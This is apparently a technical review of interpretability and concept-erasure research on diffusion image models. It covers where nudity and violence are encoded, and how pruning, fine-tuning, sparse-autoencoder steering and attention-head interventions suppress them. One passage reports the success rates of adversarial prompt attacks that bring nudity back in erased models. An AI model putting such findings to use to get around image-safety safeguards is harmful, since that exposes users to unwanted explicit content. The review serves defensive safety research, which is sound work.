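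LocoGen and the earlier tracing test cross-attention in opposite ways, which can explain why LocoGen finds control there and tracing found so little. Tracing restored one layer while all the other cross-attention layers still received the corrupted prompt. LocoGen removes the style from two layers and leaves it in the other 14. It can therefore find layers that are necessary but not sufficient, which tracing can miss.

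Five people checked LocoGen's locations by comparing 132 pairs of images from before and after the intervention. They confirmed a change 92.6% of the time, counting every rating above 1 on a scale from 1 (no change) to 5. Ratings of 4 or 5 were less common for styles (37.5%) than for objects (62%) or facts (87%). So intervening on LocoGen's layers often weakens a style without removing it.

Rewriting the key and value matrices in these layers, with a formula like the one for the text encoder, worked on every model except DeepFloyd. Basu and colleagues attribute the failure to DeepFloyd's T5 encoder, which uses attention in both directions, so tokens after the subject also carry information about it. Changing only the subject's last token therefore isn't enough. FLUX also uses T5, so edits tied to one token may have the same problem.

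They also switched off individual neurons. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, switching off 50 to 100 of the 1,280 neurons in the controlling layers removed an artist's style, though picture quality fell as they switched off more. The 2024 experiments again covered no sexual or violent content. One of the Picasso prompts includes "nude figures", but the score measured only how much the picture looked like a Picasso.

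### The layers that ESD retrains for nudity

*Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* (Yang, Cao and Xu, 2024) builds on ESD, the fine-tuning method introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota et al., 2023), and follows ESD's choice of layers. It changes only the cross-attention layers to erase an art style, and everything except those layers to erase nudity or objects.

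The choice makes sense because a user who wants a Van Gogh usually names him, and the name enters the model through cross-attention, so changing how the model responds to the name is enough. Nudity often appears even when the prompt doesn't mention it, as I2P shows. Changing the layers that process the image itself could suppress nudity regardless of the prompt's wording.

ESD removes most nudity. In their own runs on I2P, Yang and colleagues got 817 detections from the unmodified model and 122 after ESD, a drop of 85%. In *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024) got 798 before ESD and 88 after, a drop of 89%.

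That doesn't show that nudity is encoded outside cross-attention. Nguyen and colleagues also ran UCE and RECE, two methods that edit only cross-attention. UCE left 229 detections, which seems to support ESD's choice of layers, but RECE left 98, almost as few as ESD. The editing method evidently matters at least as much as the type of layer. A fair test would run ESD twice on nudity, once on each group of layers, and compare the two runs both on prompts that name nudity and on prompts that don't.

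### Pruning "skilled" feed-forward weights

*ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) looked for nudity in the 16 feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each layer expands its input into hidden units, then combines these into the output with a weight matrix $W$. ConceptPrune sets some of the weights in $W$ to zero, without retraining.

To choose them, Chavhan and colleagues ran the model on pairs of prompts such as "a photo of a naked man" and "a photo of a man", with the same starting noise for both. They scored the weight from hidden unit $j$ to output $i$ by

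$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert H_j\rVert_2$$

where $H_j$ lists the activations of unit $j$ over all prompts and image positions. A large weight on a very active unit gets a high score. They call a weight a "skilled neuron" at a given step if it meets two conditions:

- its score on the nude prompts is in the top $k$% for its output;
- its score on the nude prompts is higher than on the ordinary ones.

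Suppose a weight of −0.5 comes from a unit whose activations have a norm of 4 on the nude prompts and 3 on the others. The weight's scores are 2 and 1.5, so it meets the second condition, but it also needs to be in the top $k$%.

The second condition requires only that unit $j$ be more active on the nude prompts, by any margin, because $|W_{ij}|$ is the same in both scores and cancels. A unit that draws skin in every portrait could meet this condition by being 1% more active when the person is naked.

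For nudity, Chavhan and colleagues set $k$ to 1% and collected the skilled neurons from the first nine of 50 steps, although their formula, taken literally, covers ten. They deleted every weight that qualified at any of these steps. Across the concepts they studied, the deleted weights made up less than 3% of those in the matrices considered and, by their estimate, potentially under 0.12% of the whole model.

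Chavhan and colleagues could find the weights from the early steps alone, and they take this as a sign that objects and styles form early. But they delete the weights at all 50 steps, so the experiment doesn't show that deleting them only in the early steps would be enough. They could test that by restoring the weights after step 9 and checking whether nudity returns.

On I2P, the unmodified model produced nudity for 796 prompts and the pruned one for 47, a drop of 94%. These figures may count detections rather than prompts, because other teams report roughly 800 body-part detections for nearly the same model. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar drop when they ran ConceptPrune themselves, with detections falling by 92%, from 798 to 62.

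### Estimating the effect of every weight

Nguyen and colleagues use calculus to estimate how each weight in the model contributes to a concept, a method they call Component Attribution for Diffusion Models (CAD). They could in principle delete random subsets of weights thousands of times and fit a linear model to the results, but each trial on a diffusion model is slow.

Let $J(c, w)$ measure how strongly a model with weights $w$ expresses concept $c$. Setting weight $w_i$ to zero changes it by $-w_i$, and a first-order approximation gives the resulting drop in $J$:

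$$J(c,w) - J(c,\tilde w) \approx w_i\,\frac{\partial J(c,w)}{\partial w_i}$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the set of weights after the deletion. A weight of 0.2 with a gradient of 3 scores 0.6, so deleting it should lower $J$ by about 0.6. A weight of −0.5 with a gradient of 0.4 scores −0.2, so deleting it should strengthen the concept. One forward and one backward pass give the scores for all the weights.

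For erasure, they define $J$ as the effect of the concept's word on the predicted noise:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_b) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c)\rVert^2$$

where $c$ is "naked" and $c_b$ is a base prompt, such as an empty one, whose prediction they hold fixed when taking the gradient. The average runs over noise levels, so the scores don't show at which steps a weight matters.

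In a thousand trials that each deleted a small random set of weights from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the predicted change in $J$ correlated well with the actual change. This supports the approximation for small deletions, but the method deletes the highest-scoring weights together, and a first-order estimate is least reliable when the change is large.

Nguyen and colleagues deleted the top 0.075% of weights for "naked" from the U-Net's linear layers. The table shows their I2P results, with breast and genital counts summed from their breakdown by body part.

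| Method | Where it acts | All detections | Breasts and genitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unmodified | – | 798 | 378 |
| UCE | Cross-attention | 229 | 92 |
| RECE | Cross-attention | 98 | 43 |
| ESD | Outside cross-attention (usual setting for nudity) | 88 | 46 |
| ConceptPrune | Feed-forward layers | 62 | 20 |
| CAD-Erase | All linear layers | 43 | 25 |

CAD-Erase left the fewest detections overall, but ConceptPrune left slightly fewer detections of breasts and genitals. Harmless images matched their captions about as well after CAD-Erase as before, with CLIP scores of 31.30 after and 31.32 before.

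Deleting weights chosen for their response to "naked" removed 95% of the detections, even though most I2P prompts never mention nakedness. So these weights must do more than process that one word. ConceptPrune, which also used prompts containing "naked", supports this conclusion.

General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because deleting other weights had the opposite effect. In a second experiment, CAD-Amplify, Nguyen and colleagues deleted the 0.1% of weights with the most negative scores for nudity, and detections rose from 798 to 991.

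Still, the CAD-Erase and CAD-Amplify results suggest that the method mostly found weights for female nudity rather than nudity in general. CAD-Erase cut detections of female breasts from 271 to 6 but those of male genitals only from 18 to 13. CAD-Amplify raised detections of female breasts to 360 but left those of male genitals at 18, while detections of male breasts fell from 60 to 44. The male counts are small, and some may be detector errors. If some of the weights found also help to draw women in general, harmless portraits of women would degrade most, and an average over thousands of COCO captions could easily hide the damage.

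Tests on objects give some reason to worry about such side effects. Deleting 0.1% of the weights for "garbage truck" cut a classifier's recognition of garbage trucks from 86% to 4%, but it also cut recognition of nine other objects from 77% to 64%. Chavhan and colleagues found that erasing the English Springer, a dog breed, also removed some related breeds.

### Neurons found by comparing a model with its erased copy

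Yang and colleagues identified neurons for nudity by checking what ESD had changed. They gave the original model and the erased one the same nude prompts and compared the activations. Their score for channel $i$ of layer $\ell$ at step $t$ is

$$\rho_{\ell,i,t} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert z^{*}_{\ell,i}\rVert_1 - \lVert \tilde z_{\ell,i}\rVert_1\right]$$

where $z^*$ is the channel's activation map in the original model and $\tilde z$ the map in the erased one. They examined 22 layers in the U-Net's convolutional blocks and called the five channels with the largest drop in each layer "concept neurons".

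In an appendix, they acknowledge that the selection may be sensitive to which erased model they use, and that the best number of neurons may differ between layers and tasks. The first problem is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know where the original model encodes nudity. ESD and another erasure method could suppress nudity by quietening different channels, in which case the score would describe the edit as much as the model. Repeating the selection with models erased by UCE or RECE, and measuring how much the selected neurons overlap, would show how much the result depends on the erasure method.

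They used the concept neurons mainly to explain why erased models fail under attack. They collected 104 nude prompts that the erased model handled safely, paired each with an adversarial version, and found that the concept neurons responded more strongly than other neurons to the switch to the adversarial prompts. But a successful attack brings nudity back, so it should also reactivate the channels that became less active when nudity disappeared. The result therefore shows that the components that generate nudity remain usable after ESD, but not that these neurons cause it.

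A more direct test was to zero the top concept neuron in each layer of the ESD model. This removed more nudity but raised the FID on harmless captions from 14.3 to 17.3. Yang and colleagues suggest that the neurons are also involved in other concepts.

Their proposed method, P-ESD, avoids selecting neurons. It learns a mask $M$ of zeros and ones over the original weights $\theta^*$, with ESD's target $y$ as the goal:

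$$\min_{M}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*\odot M}(z_t, c) - y\rVert^2$$

During training, each mask entry can take any value between 0 and 1, so gradient descent can adjust it. After 250 training steps, entries above 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0. The mask for nudity deleted only 0.0012% of the weights, and nudity detections on I2P fell from 817 to 19. The FID was 13.6, slightly better than the unmodified model's 14.6.

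### Distributed or localised

Nguyen and colleagues present their results as support for a "localisation hypothesis", in contrast to the finding by Basu and colleagues that knowledge is distributed over the U-Net. The two claims are compatible. Causal tracing tests whether one layer's activations are enough to bring a concept back, while pruning tests whether the model can still produce the concept without certain weights. The activations of many layers could each be enough to bring a concept back, even if the model cannot produce it without a small set of weights scattered across those layers.

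The pruning methods also spread their deletions by design, so "localised" here means that the deleted weights are few, not that they are close together. CAD-Erase limits how many weights it deletes from each row of each linear layer. ConceptPrune selects the top 1% of weights for each output in all 16 feed-forward layers before applying its second condition. In a U-Net with 100 layers of a million weights each, deleting 750 weights from every layer would remove only 0.075% of the weights but change all 100 layers.

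Even the share of weights deleted depends on how researchers search for them. P-ESD deleted about one-sixtieth of the share that CAD-Erase did, and left fewer detections. P-ESD's training can find weights that are effective to delete together, whereas CAD scores each weight separately. A smaller set that neither method has found might exist, so the published percentages are upper limits on how many deletions are needed, not measurements of how much of the model encodes nudity.

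Deleting a weight can also block a concept without deleting what the model has learned about it. Nguyen and colleagues attacked their own pruned model with P4D and UnlearnDiff, two methods that search for a prompt to bring nudity back. The attacks succeeded 69% and 68% of the time, compared with 76% and 78% against ConceptPrune. The deleted weights are evidently important for nudity on ordinary prompts, but the remaining ones can still produce it. Nguyen and colleagues count these results as further support for localisation because some other methods do worse, but a success rate near 70% seems better evidence that much of the concept survives in the remaining weights. P-ESD held up better in tests by Yang and colleagues, where the same two attacks succeeded 18% and 14% of the time. The attack settings may differ, so this doesn't establish that P-ESD deleted more of the concept.

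These experiments therefore don't identify the U-Net blocks that matter most for nudity. A simple extension of CAD could identify them by deleting the same number of top-scoring weights from each block, one block at a time, and comparing the drop in detections with the damage to images of portraits and swimmers. Running LocoGen with "a nude man on a beach" in most layers and "a clothed man on a beach" in a few would provide a similar test for cross-attention. Some researchers have instead trained sparse autoencoders on individual blocks, which lets them compare blocks directly.

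There is even less evidence on violence and weapons. The pruning studies tested nudity, art styles and objects, and ConceptPrune also tested gender. The tested object closest to a weapon was a chain saw, and CAD-Erase cut the classifier's recognition rate for it from 69% to 0. But a chain saw is a single object with a distinctive shape, so the result may not extend to violence, which can involve many objects or none.

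## Sparse features for unsafe concepts, by block and step

While the pruning methods delete weights scattered over the whole U-Net, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) works on one block at a time. It is a small separate network that represents the block's activations as a few active features out of many thousands, in the hope that each feature has a single meaning, such as an ear or a bare chest. If nudity has its own features in a block, a researcher can see where in the image and at which steps they are active, and can suppress them without changing the model's weights.

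### Training a sparse autoencoder on denoising activations

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, ran Stable Diffusion on many prompts and saved the output of one U-Net block at every denoising step. At that block the picture is a 16 × 16 grid, and each of the 256 positions has a vector $x$ of 1,280 numbers. Every vector is a separate training example, and the autoencoder doesn't receive its position or step. It computes

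$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big),\qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder gives each of 20,480 features an activation, and TopK keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. During training, it instead keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so a detailed patch can use more than 32 features and a plain background patch fewer. The decoder rebuilds $x$ as $\hat x$ from the remaining features. Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2$ plus a small term that keeps features from becoming permanently inactive.

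A feature is therefore a direction, given by one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Its activation $z_i$ is the amount of that direction needed to rebuild the vector at one position and one step. A feature might have an activation of 3 over a man's chest at step 20 and 0 everywhere in the sky. Plotting the activations on the grid gives a heat map. Training uses no concept labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature represents.

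The autoencoder for objects also left 18% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and editing its features cannot remove any information about nudity in that remainder.

### Choosing a block and scoring its features

To choose a block, Cywiński and Deja bypassed the U-Net's cross-attention blocks one at a time and inspected the resulting images. Bypassing up.1.1 damaged objects the most, though they stayed visible. Bypassing the next block, up.1.2, removed the art style almost completely. Both come soon after the middle block, close to where LocoGen found control over objects and styles.

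This test covered only objects and styles, and they published example pictures from it, not scores. For nudity they reused the object block, up.1.1, so their nudity result can show that an edit there works, but not that up.1.1 is better than any other block.

They score feature $i$ for concept $c$ separately at each step $t$:

$$\text{score}(i,t,c) = \frac{\mu(i,t,D_c)}{\sum_j \mu(j,t,D_c)+\delta} - \frac{\mu(i,t,D_{\neg c})}{\sum_j \mu(j,t,D_{\neg c})+\delta}$$

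Here $\mu$ is the feature's average activation, $D_c$ contains activations from pictures with the concept, $D_{\neg c}$ contains activations from pictures without it, and $\delta$ prevents division by zero. If a feature accounts for 2% of all activation on nude pictures and 0.3% on the rest, its score is 0.017. At each step, the method selects the highest-scoring features, except those that are almost never or almost always active.

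During generation, it changes a selected feature only where its activation exceeds the average over all the pictures used for scoring:

$$z_i' = \gamma_c\,\mu(i,t,D_c)\,z_i$$

The multiplier $\gamma_c$ is negative, so the edit reverses the feature rather than setting it to zero. With hypothetical values of $z_i = 2$, $\mu = 0.5$ and $\gamma_c = -20$, the feature's activation goes from 2 to −20. Each decoder column has length 1, so the activation vector moves by 22 along the feature's direction, which had contributed only 2.

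### Nudity falls, violence doesn't

For nudity, Cywiński and Deja trained an autoencoder on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 30,000 COCO captions, adding the prompts "naked man" and "naked woman" so that the training data included nudity. They selected features active on those two prompts and inactive on COCO captions. On I2P, nudity detections fell from 743 to 18. On harmless captions, the FID rose slightly, from 14.04 to 14.37, and the CLIP score fell from 31.34 to 30.89.

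The selection could also pick features that aren't specific to nudity. A picture of "naked man" probably shows one large, central person, while a COCO picture may show a kitchen or a street, so a feature for "large central person" could score well too. Prompt pairs that differ only in nudity, like ConceptPrune's, would have filtered out such features.

In a test on the other I2P categories, SAeUron had almost no effect on violence prompts. Q16 flagged 46.3% of the unmodified model's pictures for these prompts and 46.9% of those made with SAeUron. The rate rose from 37.5% to 40.7% for harassment and fell from 59.5% to 53.9% for shocking content. Cywiński and Deja explain that their features correspond to individual visual objects, so the method can remove nudity or blood but struggles with abstract notions like hate and violence.

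That explanation is plausible but untested, because they give no separate score for blood. The training data may matter as much. If this autoencoder also learned from COCO captions, which describe everyday scenes, it probably learned few features for wounds or guns. Choi and colleagues reduced violence considerably by guiding the model away from a list of concrete words, including "blood", "gun" and "wounded". To test whether violence is too abstract for this approach, one could train an autoencoder on pictures that show these things and select features for each word.

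### One feature, two features or 205

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, object that SAeUron spreads each concept over too many features, a problem known as feature splitting. Their remedy is to label the training data. They start from an ordinary autoencoder, assign each concept $c$ the feature $i_c$ with the highest score, and continue training with an extra loss whenever the concept is present:

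$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CA}} = -\log \sigma(v_{i_c})$$

where $v_{i_c}$ is the feature's activation before TopK. At $v = 0$ the loss is 0.69 and at $v = 4$ it is 0.02, so training makes the assigned feature strongly active. For "flowers", the highest score of any feature rose from 0.0166 to 0.0404. The loss has to stay small relative to the reconstruction term. When they weighted it at 10 instead of 3, the model produced completely white images.

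They tested nudity on the same model and prompts as SAeUron:

| Detections on I2P | Features steered | Total | Breasts and genitals | Feet, bellies, armpits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unmodified | – | 743 | 333 | 381 |
| SAeUron | 205 | 18 | 5 | 10 |
| SAEmnesia | 1 | 47 | 16 | 29 |
| SAEmnesia | 2 | 9 | 4 | 4 |

With two features, SAEmnesia has half as many detections as SAeUron, but nearly all of the difference is in feet and armpits. For breasts and genitals, SAEmnesia has 4 detections and SAeUron has 5.

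The run with two features also used a multiplier about twelve times as large (−600 instead of −49), so either the second feature or the stronger steering may have removed the remaining nudity. Running the first feature alone at −600 would show whether the second was needed. Cassano and colleagues say they used two features because the training data had two nude prompts, one for each sex. But steering one feature had already cut detections of female breasts from 266 to 11 and of male breasts from 42 to 2, so that feature wasn't specific to either sex.

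Cassano and colleagues say SAeUron requires 205 features, but that may not be the minimum. The autoencoder has 20,480 features, and 1% of that is 204.8, so 205 looks like a round percentage that someone chose. The number of features needed depends on how a particular autoencoder divides up the activations rather than on the diffusion model, since SAEmnesia edits the same block of the same model using only two features.

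The size of the edit doesn't depend much on the number of features either. Whatever the number, the decoder adds up all the changes, so the diffusion model receives one altered vector at each position:

$$\Delta x = \sum_{i}(z_i' - z_i)\,w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the decoder column of feature $i$. If the 205 features tend to be active together in fixed proportions, steering them all is the same as steering along a single direction. A need for 205 features would therefore be weak evidence that nudity is spread out. The better evidence about location is that an edit to one block removed about 98% of the detections, although the later blocks still read the prompt and could have put nudity back.

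*Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) compares concepts within the same publicly available, general-purpose autoencoders and finds that nudity involves fewer and less dispersed features than "church" or "parachute".

The accuracy of these edits on objects is harder to compare, because published results for SAeUron differ. Cassano and colleagues report an average of 91.5% for SAEmnesia over three measures of removal and retention, and 82.3% for SAeUron when they ran its released code. The figures in SAeUron's own paper average 90.0%, which would reduce SAEmnesia's advantage from 9.2 points to 1.5.

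### Switching the features off hardly removes anything

If the selected features carried a concept on their own, setting them to zero should remove it. Cywiński and Deja tried a range of multipliers, including zero, on cats, dogs and towers. Their measure of removal is the share of pictures in which a classifier no longer recognises the object:

| Object no longer recognised | Multiplier 0 | Multiplier −5 | Multiplier −20 |
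|---|---|---|---|
| 1 feature | 1.3% | 5.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 features | 1.7% | 68.3% | 71.7% |
| 20 features | 8.7% | 73.7% | 95.7% |

Zeroing 20 features removed the object in fewer than one picture in ten. The edit leaves below-average activations alone, which weakens this test a little, but the contrast is still very large. The features were evidently not necessary for drawing a cat, since the remaining activations were enough. Reversing the features works because it pushes the activations away from cats. SAeUron is therefore more like steering along a direction built from features than like removing a component. Nobody has published the same grid for nudity, and it would be worth having, because a multiplier of −600 suggests that nudity may behave the same way.

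One objection to steering with features is that a large negative value may remove the concept by damaging the picture, because TopK activations are normally positive and later layers never received such values in training. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called PER that avoids such activations by replacing the patches that contain the concept with clean ones. The autoencoder's features would then only have to detect the concept.

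The published numbers partly support the objection. In the grid above, going from multiplier 0 to −20 with 20 features modestly lowered recognition of the other objects, from 98.9% to 93.5%. The FIDs that Cassano and colleagues list for SAeUron differ far more, at 1.3 for removing styles and 124 for removing objects. Styles need only one feature and a multiplier of −1, while the object multipliers averaged about −21. But SAEmnesia's object multipliers averaged only −6.6, and its FID was still 111. Multipliers from two autoencoders aren't strictly comparable, because the push also depends on how active the features are. Removing an object changes a picture a lot by any method, so the gap between styles and objects can't all be damage from steering.

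For nudity, image quality should be measured on what nude prompts produce after the edit, but the FID of 14.37 is for COCO captions, where nudity features should rarely be active and the edit should rarely happen. SAEmnesia's scores on those captions are identical for one feature at −49 and two at −600. *Concept Acupuncturist* reports that suppressing nudity sometimes removed the entire person, and NudeNet would count such an image as a complete success. The paper attributes the removal partly to the strength of the suppression and partly to the method giving the model no alternative, such as a clothed body.

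Replacing patches is difficult because a clean patch has to fit the pose and lighting of the patches around it. It also requires an accurate detector. In *PEAK* (2026), another method based on sparse autoencoders, the selected features separated nudity prompts from matched prompts with an average AUROC above 0.8. At 0.8, a feature ranks one in five pairs of nudity and matched prompts in the wrong order, which is too many errors to choose which patches to replace using a single feature. A combination of features might do better.

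### Concepts that share features

SAeUron has some severe side effects that are not visible in its average scores. When Cywiński and Deja removed cats by steering a single feature, a classifier recognised cats in 0.6% of the pictures meant to show cats, but it also recognised dogs in 0% of the pictures meant to show dogs and rabbits in 3% of those meant to show rabbits. Removing rabbits left dogs intact but eliminated cats. The "cat" feature must have covered much of what these animals have in common.

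Nudity has close neighbours too, such as swimmers and statues, and the I2P and COCO scores would hardly register damage to them.

Kim and colleagues trace such side effects to the training objective. An autoencoder that has to rebuild activations from a few features does well to share one feature between related concepts. Their method, SAEParate, adds a loss that pulls examples of the same concept together and pushes different concepts apart. For each example it averages the features over the picture, giving more weight to positions with high cross-attention to the concept's word, and scales the result to a vector $u_i$ of length 1. With $s_{ij} = (u_i\cdot u_j)/\tau$ as the similarity of two examples and $P(i)$ as the set of other examples that share example $i$'s label, the loss for example $i$ is

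$$\mathcal{L}_i = \log\Big(\sum_{k\neq i} e^{s_{ik}}\Big) - \operatorname*{mean}_{j\in P(i)}\, s_{ij}$$

The loss is small when $u_i$ is close to other examples of its own concept and far from examples of other concepts. The constant $\tau$ controls how heavily the nearest examples of other concepts count. "Dogs in cartoon style" and "flowers in cartoon style" have different labels, so the loss pushes them apart even though they share a style. SAeUron did not separate them well, so removing cartoon dogs also damaged cartoon flowers. Kim and colleagues report that their method improves removal on benchmark, unseen and safety-critical concepts, with the largest gains when the concept to remove closely resembles one to keep.

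"Naked man" and "naked woman" are such a pair. With separate labels, the loss would drive their features apart, and a service could then suppress one and keep the other. A safeguard would normally suppress both, so this separation is of little use to it. Separating "naked man" from "man in swimming trunks" would be much more useful, and the same technique could do it.

Separation obtained with labels is weaker evidence about the diffusion model than separation that emerges without them. SAEParate also adds a hidden layer to the encoder so that it can compute distinctions a linear encoder would miss. Hewitt and Liang's random-label test showed how much a probe with a hidden layer can learn on its own. Separate features for two concepts show that the activations contain enough information to distinguish the concepts, but the U-Net may still use the same components to draw both.

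### Whether a concept keeps its features as denoising proceeds

SAeUron uses one autoencoder for all steps but selects features separately at each step, so the selection can change during a run. Cywiński and Deja found that most features are either active mainly in the early steps, where they cover broad areas of the object or background, or active in the middle and late steps, where they respond to details such as ears and paws. The most important features for dogs therefore change as the image develops. They show this for objects but not for nudity.

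The early features are also less specific. In roughly the first ten of 100 steps, the method selected one feature for both cats and dogs, which was active on the heads of both animals. Later, the features selected for cats were inactive or only weakly active on dogs. The main version of SAEmnesia, which uses labelled training, had the same overlap at ten steps. If nudity follows this pattern, its early features may represent the human body in general, and an edit in the first steps could also change clothed people.

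Cywiński and Deja trained a simple classifier to identify the object from the features at each step. They recorded the features during the prediction made without the prompt, so the prompt could influence the classifier only through the partly formed image. This is a better control than most of the early detectors had. With all features, accuracy rose as denoising went on. With only 40 selected features, two for each of 20 objects, accuracy was high at most steps, and 40 random features also did much better than chance. Many features besides the ones the method steers therefore contain information about the object, which is consistent with the failure of zeroing.

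In *PEAK*, the average AUROC of features for nudity stayed above 0.8 at every step, and the selected features were active on the relevant parts of the body. This suggests that features for nudity can be useful throughout a run. But the average could also stay level if some features were good early and others late, as we would expect from the two groups in SAeUron. Plotting each feature's AUROC separately would show which is happening.

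Supervised training can impose a continuity across steps that an ordinary autoencoder's features lack. Cassano and colleagues compared heat maps for "rabbits" and "architectures". The unsupervised autoencoder's top feature covered the object incompletely and inconsistently from step to step, while their labelled feature, which they had trained to be active at every step whenever the concept was present, covered it much more steadily. SAEParate's loss has a similar effect because it treats activations from neighbouring steps as two views of the same concept. With either method, a feature's persistence through the whole run is partly a product of the labels.

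An edit doesn't always need the early features. For their example pictures, Cassano and colleagues steered only during the last 25 of 50 steps, to reduce visual artefacts, and bears and sandwiches still disappeared. Dong and colleagues, using a different edit on a different model, had found that the causal periods for objects lay mostly in the first half of the run. If the bear and sandwich examples are typical, late steering can remove an object whose outline has already formed.

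## Which blocks and attention heads matter in diffusion transformers

A diffusion transformer's blocks all have the same shape, so researchers can only find the important ones by measuring, whereas a U-Net's blocks differ in size and position, which gives some idea of where to start looking. Researchers have mostly measured attention between the image and the prompt's words, ranked blocks or heads by it, and then intervened at the top-ranked ones to see whether the image changed.

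### Ranking blocks by what a word adds to the picture

*Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei et al., 2025) ranks the blocks of PixArt-α, SANA and FLUX. The first two have separate cross-attention layers, as a U-Net does. The ranking covers six kinds of content: art styles, celebrities, copyrighted characters, landmarks, animals, and safety-related content such as "a naked woman" or "a dead body covered in blood". Each prompt has a neutral version, such as "a character walking through a desert" for "the Batman walking through a desert".

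Because attention weights ignore how much a token's value vector contains, Zarei and colleagues measured the size of what arrives. For image position $i$ and prompt token $j$, a block's attention contribution is

$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\lVert \sum_{h} a^{h}_{ij}\, v^{h}_{j} W^{h}_{o} \Big\rVert_2$$

where $a^h_{ij}$ is the attention weight in head $h$, $v^h_j$ is the token's value vector, and $W^h_o$ is the matrix that writes the head's result into the image features. With one head, and leaving $W_o$ aside, a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5 contributes 0.5. A token with a weight of 0.3 and a vector of length 1 contributes only 0.3.

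The ranking averages the contribution over the whole picture, though, so a small object such as a pistol may count for little.

To test the ranking, Zarei and colleagues generated pictures from the original prompt but gave the top $K$ blocks the neutral prompt. If Batman disappears from the picture, the model relied on his name in those blocks to generate him. LocoGen makes a similar swap in U-Nets but has to try every set of adjacent layers, whereas the ranking shows which blocks to try first. In PixArt-α, the swap changes only the input to cross-attention. In FLUX, they ran the model on both prompts and copied the text tokens from the neutral run into the chosen blocks. They then used LLaVA, a vision-language model, to check whether the content was still in the picture.

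Swapping in a neutral prompt at every block would remove any content, so the useful result is the smallest number of blocks that is enough. That number is harder to interpret in FLUX because each block passes its text tokens to the next. Unless the researchers restore the original tokens after each swap, all later blocks also use the neutral prompt, and an early block can look important when the effect comes from later ones.

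In PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, swapping the prompt in four blocks was enough to remove the style of about 80% of artists. Removing Picasso's style took six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's took about 12. In SANA, the same few blocks consistently ranked highly, while in PixArt-α the high ranks were more spread out, although a few blocks still dominated.

In FLUX, swapping in a neutral prompt removed copyrighted characters, landmarks and celebrities much more readily than animals. Zarei and colleagues conclude that knowledge about animals is spread over more blocks. The choice of neutral prompts may also explain part of the difference. If "a black panther" is replaced with something like "an animal", the model may sometimes draw a panther anyway, whereas it will rarely draw Batman when given "a character". A useful baseline would be how often the neutral prompt alone produces each target.

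Safety-related content is one of the six kinds, but when Zarei and colleagues discuss how the kinds differ, they don't say whether it is concentrated in a few blocks or spread across many. The category also includes both nudity and gore, so an average over it can't show whether the two depend on the same blocks.

They tested whether the ranking helps with erasure, using 30 art styles in PixArt-α. Fine-tuning the top five blocks removed a style about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. It also preserved other styles better, ran 15–20% faster and used about 30% less memory. Fine-tuning five randomly chosen blocks would be a good control, because changing fewer weights may protect other styles regardless of which blocks are changed.

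### Heads that attend to "nude"

Zhang and colleagues ranked individual attention heads by a sensitivity score, $S_k$, which averages a word's attention weight over only the top 5% of image positions (about 51 of 1,024 for a 512 × 512 pixel image). This score suits small objects better than Zarei and colleagues' average does, but it doesn't account for the size of the value vector.

For one explicit prompt in FLUX.1-dev, the attention heads most sensitive to the word "nude", averaged over all steps, were mainly in blocks 6 to 27. Most other heads scored close to zero. The sensitive heads are few, but their main range spans 22 of the 57 blocks, from the last 14 double-stream blocks through the first eight single-stream ones. The scores don't cover the other words the prompt uses to describe nudity.

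Zhang and colleagues support the claim of sparsity with a larger test, in which the top 5% of heads accounted for 78.2% of total sensitivity. The test used 1,500 prompts about 100 ordinary objects from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and none about nudity or violence. They ranked the heads separately for each prompt, so the top 5% may differ between prompts. The percentage is a share of attention and doesn't measure how much these heads affect the picture.

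Zhang and colleagues found causal evidence by setting the attention weights on "nude" to zero in some heads. Doing this in the most sensitive 5% of heads removed the nudity completely. The picture was still unsafe when they did it in the least sensitive 99%, even though only about 14 heads could still attend to the word.

"Nude" can also reach a FLUX picture through the CLIP summary vector, padding tokens, or neighbouring words that have absorbed some of its meaning. The 99% test alone couldn't exclude these routes. But they were just as open in the 5% test, where the nudity disappeared, so in this example these routes weren't enough to produce nudity without the sensitive heads.

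The experiment is well designed, but the published result is only a row of example pictures. Repeating it on 100 nude prompts with several seeds, and comparing the top 5% of heads with random sets of 68 heads, would show how often such a small set determines the outcome.

### The head vector as a signature

Zhang and colleagues list a word's sensitivity in each of the 1,368 heads to form its attention head vector, which they propose as a signature of what the model tends to draw. They classified each vector from the 1,500 object prompts by its nearest neighbour and identified the correct object 98.7% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing.

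Guessing is too weak a baseline, though, because each vector belongs to the token that names the object, so a prompt-only baseline would be right every time. The result shows that different words produce different attention patterns, but not that these patterns predict what appears in the generated image. Testing whether they do would require many seeds per prompt, and all the object vectors came from a single seed.

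The accuracy at individual steps also suggests that the signature mostly reflects the word. It was close to 100% at step 1, when the latent is pure noise, and fell to about 94% by the last step. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model relying on the text most at the start and concentrating on visual detail later.

Zhang and colleagues also tested each block's 24 heads alone. The middle blocks did best. The best block reached 90.2% and several were below 60%, while all the blocks together reached 99.6% in this test. Zhang and colleagues infer that no single block contains all the information, but a classifier given 24 numbers, one per head, will usually do worse than one given all 1,368. Using 24 heads drawn from across the network would be a fairer comparison.

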